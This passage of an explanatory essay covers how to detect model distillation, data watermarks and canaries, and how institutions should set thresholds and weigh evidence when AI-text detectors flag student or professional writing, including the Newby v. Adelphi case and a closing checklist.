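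Different measures of similarity can also identify different models as the closest match. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, found DeepSeek most similar to Gemini and Claude, but they compared the labels that models gave to texts, such as "human" or "ChatGPT", rather than the models' own writing. In that test, Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and Llama agreed with each other almost perfectly because all three answered "human" nearly every time. CAPA wouldn't correct for this, since it adjusts for the models' accuracy but not for a tendency to favour one answer.

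A model can also resemble another for reasons that involve no secret campaign:

- Both companies trained on much of the same web text, including the same encyclopedias, forums and code.
- Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of chatbot answers online, and later models learn from them. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) shows DeepSeek-V3 giving its name as ChatGPT. It could have picked that up from posted conversations, much as Rand McNally could have picked up Agloe from county records.
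- Companies use similar methods to make models polite, organised and cautious, which pushes their prose towards the same style.

In the second case the student really did learn from the teacher's words, but nobody had to query the teacher to get them.

### Comparing a suspect with independent models

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that shared word sequences alone don't reliably identify a student's teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, did better. A reference model can also help by showing how much of the resemblance would exist even if the student hadn't learned from the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tested seven models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. A measure of shared word sequences picked the right teacher from ten candidates 33% of the time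 on its own and every time with a reference model. But the true teacher was always among the candidates, and a method that ranks them will put one first even if the student learned from none of them.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead tested one named teacher, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained 50 copies of a small Llama model on the teacher's written-out reasoning, and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions rather than the teacher's output. They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, word by word. On a single question, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, with an AUROC of at most 0.67. Adding up the evidence from 500 questions separated the groups perfectly.

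The independent copies provide a p-value, which estimates how often an independently trained model would match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. With 50 copies, the p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 2%. Claiming a rate of one in 1,000 would require 999 copies, which would be very expensive for a large model.

A more serious gap in the comparison is that none of the independent copies learned from a different model's reasoning. A suspect model trained on another chatbot's explanations might resemble Qwen's students more than it resembles models that saw only reference answers. To identify a particular teacher, the investigator should also train students on other teachers' explanations.

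The test also assumes that the teacher's owner knows which questions the suspect's owner asked, so it needs the access records here too. With those records, the teacher's owner could add another control by generating new answers to similar questions and never sending them to anyone. If the suspect predicts the answers it allegedly received much better than the unsent ones, a generally similar style can't be the reason.

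*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model was built from a developer's model by using the order of the developer's training texts. Models tend to memorize recent texts better than early ones. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, a model built independently should show no bias toward the later texts, while one built from the developer's model may still show it. Because the order is random, the developer can calculate the exact chance of a false accusation, but the test requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

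### Canaries and watermark traces

A canary is a random string that someone plants in a document to find out later whether a model was trained on it. If a model completes a random 12-digit number correctly at the first attempt, the chance of a lucky guess is one in a trillion. But the model may have been trained on a quotation of the number instead of the original document. A developer can also search its training data for strings that look random and delete them.

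*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark that is harder to spot, made of plausible passages that give several attributes to something that doesn't exist. Models memorized the invented facts better when the passages were longer, made up more of the training data and covered more attributes. If each of five attributes is drawn at random from ten equally plausible options, a model that never saw the passages has a 1-in-100,000 chance of guessing all five. The draw has to be random because a model might guess an obvious choice without having seen the passages.

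An AI company can't easily plant falsehoods in its answers, because honest customers would read them too. The US agencies nevertheless suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that any customer a company wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A watermark avoids this problem because it only influences the choice between acceptable words. A student model trained on enough watermarked text learns the same slight preferences, but an independent model would not be expected to share them, because they come from a secret key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, named this effect radioactivity. They could detect training on watermarked text with high confidence, but training on unmarked text was hard to detect in realistic conditions.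 *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports a p-value below 1 in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

Sander and colleagues repeated the test for TextSeal with a teacher model that generated solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a smaller student model on about 2,400 solutions with the TextSeal watermark, and others on solutions with one of two rival watermarks or no watermark. Then they ran each student on the solutions again and recorded the token it rated most likely at every position. If the watermark had carried over, the predicted tokens would tend to score highly under the secret key.

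All three watermarks left a clear trace. For TextSeal the p-value was about $10^{-84}$, or about $10^{-110}$ with more weight on high-entropy positions. Mathematics leaves few free choices per sentence, but the test combined between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions for each student. Sander and colleagues counted each context only once per solution, because a student can copy a high-scoring token from earlier in the same text without learning anything about the watermark.

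The owner of a closed model is unlikely to let an accuser run this test, because it requires the model's predictions at every position. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's text. A student model trained on 40,000 watermarked passages reproduced the watermark in its own text. But students trained on the same teacher's unwatermarked text set off the test slightly more often than the intended 1%, so the paper recommends including these students when setting the threshold.

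Even a very small p-value shows only that a model trained on watermarked text, not how its developer got that text. People post watermarked answers from Gemini and Claude online. As these answers accumulate, a company that never opened an account with Google or Anthropic may train on enough of them to leave a trace. A provider could reduce this doubt by giving each large customer a separate key. A trace of one customer's key in a rival's model would then suggest that the text was first sent to that customer, although the customer might have published it.

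## Deciding what to do with a flag

Whoever receives a flag has to judge how likely it is to be right and then decide what to do. If there is a 50% chance that a chatbot wrote the learner's essay, her teacher has good reason to ask how she wrote it, but not to open a misconduct case. The right threshold therefore depends on what will happen to people whose work is flagged.

### Setting a threshold from tolerated errors

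A score of 0.9 from one detector may mean something quite different from 0.9 from another. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* therefore recommends starting from a policy cap, the highest false positive rate that an institution will accept. The institution runs the detector on texts that it knows people wrote, and raises the threshold until the share of flagged texts is no higher than the cap. It can then compare detectors by how much AI writing each one misses. These are the results for passages by Claude Opus 4:

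| Detector | Missed at a cap of 0.01% | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 51% | 23% | 14% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 3% | 3% |

GPTZero gave 0.7% of the human passages a score above 0.9, and it could meet a stricter cap only by flagging nothing at all.

The results for the 0.01% cap are less reliable than they look. Jabarian and Imas had 1,992 human passages, so a single false flag is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap. Pangram and Originality.ai each had one false flag. Here too, Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds using the same passages they tested on.

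A university might still want a cap that strict, because students submit many essays. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) calculates that at a false positive rate of 1%, an honest student who writes 70 essays has a 50.5% chance of at least one false flag. To lower that chance to 1%, the university would need a cap of about 1 in 7,000 essays. Both figures assume that errors are random. In practice, a detector would probably flag the same students repeatedly, because their style resembles a model's.

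Teachers can run a small version of this test on their own students' old work. For *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle ran 278 class responses from before ChatGPT through Pangram, which flagged none. With a sample that small, the true false positive rate could still be about 1%, so the result supports a cap of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are machine-written. Its detector flags 80% of the machine-written essays and 1% of the others. That makes 800 correct flags and 90 false ones, so about 90% of the flags are correct.

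Now let 2,000 of those essays come from language learners, and let the detector's false positive rate be 10% for them. Nothing else changes.

| | Learners | Other students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| True flags | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| False flags | 180 | 72 | 252 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 90% | 76% |

A flag on a learner's essay is now more likely to be wrong than right. Learners write a fifth of the essays and receive 71% of the false flags. The university would miss this if it looked only at the overall false positive rate of 2.8%.

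The university could apply the cap to each group separately. Raising the threshold for everyone would protect the learners but let more AI writing through. Raising it only for learners would miss more of their AI-written essays and require the university to sort its students by first language.

### Turnitin's 20% rule

Turnitin hides low scores as a safeguard. Its model labels each sentence as human or AI, and the score is the percentage of sentences labelled AI. If the score is between 1% and 19%, the teacher sees an asterisk instead of a number, and no highlighted sentences. This rule dates from 8 July 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. Originally, in 2023, Turnitin showed the asterisk next to the number because false positives were more common at low scores, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

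Turnitin aims to keep the false positive rate under 1% for documents it scores as more than 20% AI-written, and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. It tests each new version on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT.

The rule works well against scattered errors. If each sentence in an honest 40-sentence essay had an independent 5% chance of being mislabeled, 87% of such essays would contain at least one mislabeled sentence, but only about one in 1,400 would have 20% or more of their sentences mislabeled. The rule helps the B1 learner much less, because her plain style runs through the whole essay, and a model that mislabels one of her sentences will probably mislabel many.

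The percentage is also a poor basis for choosing a penalty. In the study of 81 essays, Turnitin often scored essays with little AI writing too high and those with a lot too low, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied using AI to write the essay. He submitted results from two other detectors that rated it human-written, but he lost his appeal.

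In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. She held that an email from the professor undermined the charge. After the university found Newby responsible, the professor had written to him that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. He advised Newby to remind the office that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Marber also faulted Adelphi for denying Newby an adviser of his choice and for ignoring the two contrary results. In her view, the right to appeal was meaningless because the official who issued the finding had also ruled on the appeal.

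In cases like this, New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is reliable, or whether Newby had used AI. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found he had not used AI, which goes further than the decision. The two contrary detector results didn't prove that either, since nobody had shown how often those detectors miss AI writing. Adelphi erred by accepting one detector's result without considering the others.

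### What each response costs an innocent person

| Response to a flag | Cost if the person did nothing wrong |
|---|---|
| Showing the matching source | A minute or two to see that it is a stock phrase or a standard function |
| Blocking a code suggestion | A few minutes of typing, or a less tested version of the code |
| Asking for an explanation | A meeting and some worry |
| Rejecting a manuscript | A lost sale or job, often with no chance to reply |
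| Opening a case | Months of stress, perhaps legal fees and a disciplinary record |

In the example with 252 false flags, a 15-minute conversation with each student would take 63 hours. Opening a case against each would put 252 innocent students through a formal investigation. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites research in which students who had been through cheating proceedings called the experience "mess, stress and trauma". Newby waited 14 months from the accusation to the judgment, and his parents hired a lawyer.

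Editors, unlike teachers, can turn work down without giving a reason. Neil Clarke publishes *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that had to close to submissions for a time in 2023 because it received so many AI-written stories. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," Clarke says in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings.

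A quiet rejection protects the writer's reputation, but it also hides the error. If ten magazines use the same detector, a writer whose style sets it off could be rejected by all ten and never learn why. NPR also interviewed Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. The client says she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags, and she now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping her writing will look human.

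### Evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance

A second detector adds little, because it measures the same style. Some teachers give the essay question to a chatbot and compare its answer with the student's. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues against this, because the task and academic conventions can make the answers similar without any copying. Evidence of how the student produced the work avoids this problem.

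**Drafts and version history.** A word processor's version history can show an essay growing over several hours, with false starts and deletions. But a student can type out a chatbot's answer. One student quoted in *Accused* (2023), a study of how students respond to ChatGPT allegations, warned that such proof works only "until they accuse you of using a second computer or your phone". Bassett and colleagues add that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a history that looks human.

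Missing drafts are harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on whether the teacher asked students to keep them. The learner's flag left a 47% chance that AI wrote her essay. If her teacher told the class to keep a version history, perhaps 90% of honest students and 30% of those who submitted AI writing could produce a convincing one. In that case, the probability falls to 23% if she has one and rises to 86% if she doesn't. If the teacher never mentioned it, perhaps only 40% of honest students and 10% of the others would have one, and its absence would raise the probability only to 57%. Bassett and colleagues go further, saying that missing drafts are never evidence of misconduct. They are right that a teacher who wants drafts should say so in writing beforehand.

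Even with advance notice, documenting their work is a burden on honest students. University of Kentucky's CELT warns that it can distract them from the assignment. Software that records every keystroke also discourages them from trying out ideas, since someone may later study their worst sentences. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* states that the university, not the student, has to prove its case, but a student who is flagged by a detector and has no drafts may feel that she has to prove her innocence.

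**Commit logs.** Programmers usually save their work as a series of dated changes, called commits. The log of these commits can show that a function existed before the public file it matches, which rules out that file as the source. But programmers can alter the dates, so a copy of the log on someone else's server is better evidence. A gradual series of commits is weaker evidence that a person wrote the code than it used to be, because coding agents make commits too.

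A teacher can ask a flagged student to explain aloud why she chose her examples. This tests whether she understands the essay, which isn't quite the same as whether she wrote it. A student can study a chatbot's essay before the meeting, and an honest student can freeze, particularly in a second language. Bassett and colleagues accept oral questions as part of an assessment but argue that a student under investigation has a right to silence. A short conversation with every student after a major essay would respect that right, because no one would be there under suspicion.

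**Supervised work.** In spring 2026 an economics class at Brown University averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm. The professor then held the final in person. The average for the 59 students who finished the course fell from 95.7 to 48.8, and their two scores had a correlation of only 0.06. Topaz and Bahl show that nerves or a harder exam would not normally make the correlation this low. Widespread use of AI on the midterm could have, but so could a final that tested different material. No one can tell from the scores which students used AI, if any did. The professor voided the midterm, which required no proof against any student but also took marks from students who had earned them.

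### Whether to keep a detector

Detectors do catch AI writing that teachers would otherwise have to spot by instinct. Pangram flagged none of the older responses in Reagle's course, but 6% of those from 2023 and 42% of those from autumn 2025. False positives are unlikely to explain such a rise in one course, unless students had begun to write like chatbots. People who judge by instinct also make mistakes. Davis's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a 2026 memo from Washington State University, cites research in which even experts wrongly flagged at least 4% of human texts.

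Bassett and colleagues would drop detectors. They argue that a score can't show that AI use is more likely than not, because nobody knows what share of papers are AI-written. But the detector in their own example catches 90% of AI papers and flags 1% of human ones, so a flag is more likely right than wrong if more than about 1.1% of papers are AI-written. For the learner, the bigger uncertainty is whether that 1% error rate applies to her. And even if 10% of papers were AI-written, a university that punished every flagged student would punish one innocent student for every ten guilty ones.

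The other main argument for dropping detectors is that they catch careless users and miss careful ones. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram and GPTZero then caught no more than 4% of them, although both had flagged many human-written abstracts that a model had only polished. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram missed at most 5% of passages from a different humanizer, so whether humanized text is caught depends on which tools the student and the university use.

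Washington State's experience is a stronger reason to stop. The university already barred staff from basing a case on a detector alone. Yet Davis reports that from 2023 to 2025, a third of its hearings on AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector result was the only evidence. The university's own rules should have prevented those hearings, even if some of the students were guilty. It cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 and kept the plagiarism checker.

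A detector is worth keeping as a first screen if someone has measured its errors on writers like the university's students and a flag leads only to a few questions. If staff keep turning flags into misconduct cases, the university is better off without it.

### A checklist for any flag

These steps work for AI-text detectors, text-matching tools, memorization filters and watermark tests.

1. Find out what the check compared: a style, stored documents, public or training text, or word choices under a secret key.
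2. Set aside everything that the task supplied, such as template text, quotations, words from the prompt and answers that could take only one form. If nothing distinctive is left, stop here.
3. Find out how often the check flags independent work by similar authors on the same task. If nobody has measured this, don't attach a probability to the flag.
4. Ask how many items the check searched and how many it flagged.
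5. Calculate the probability for a low and a high base rate. If they would lead to different decisions, look for more evidence.
6. Look for evidence that doesn't rely on resemblance, such as drafts, dated commits or access records. Don't count a second detector as independent.
7. Show the author the flagged passage and ask about it before deciding anything. If it becomes a formal case, allow an adviser and have someone else hear the appeal.
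8. Check whether the author broke a rule. Standard wording, a cited method or permitted help with grammar may need no action.
9. Choose the mildest response that solves the problem. A missing citation can be added, and a programmer can rewrite a licensed function or include its licence.
10. Record the flags that turned out to be wrong, by task and group of writers, and raise the threshold if they exceed the cap.
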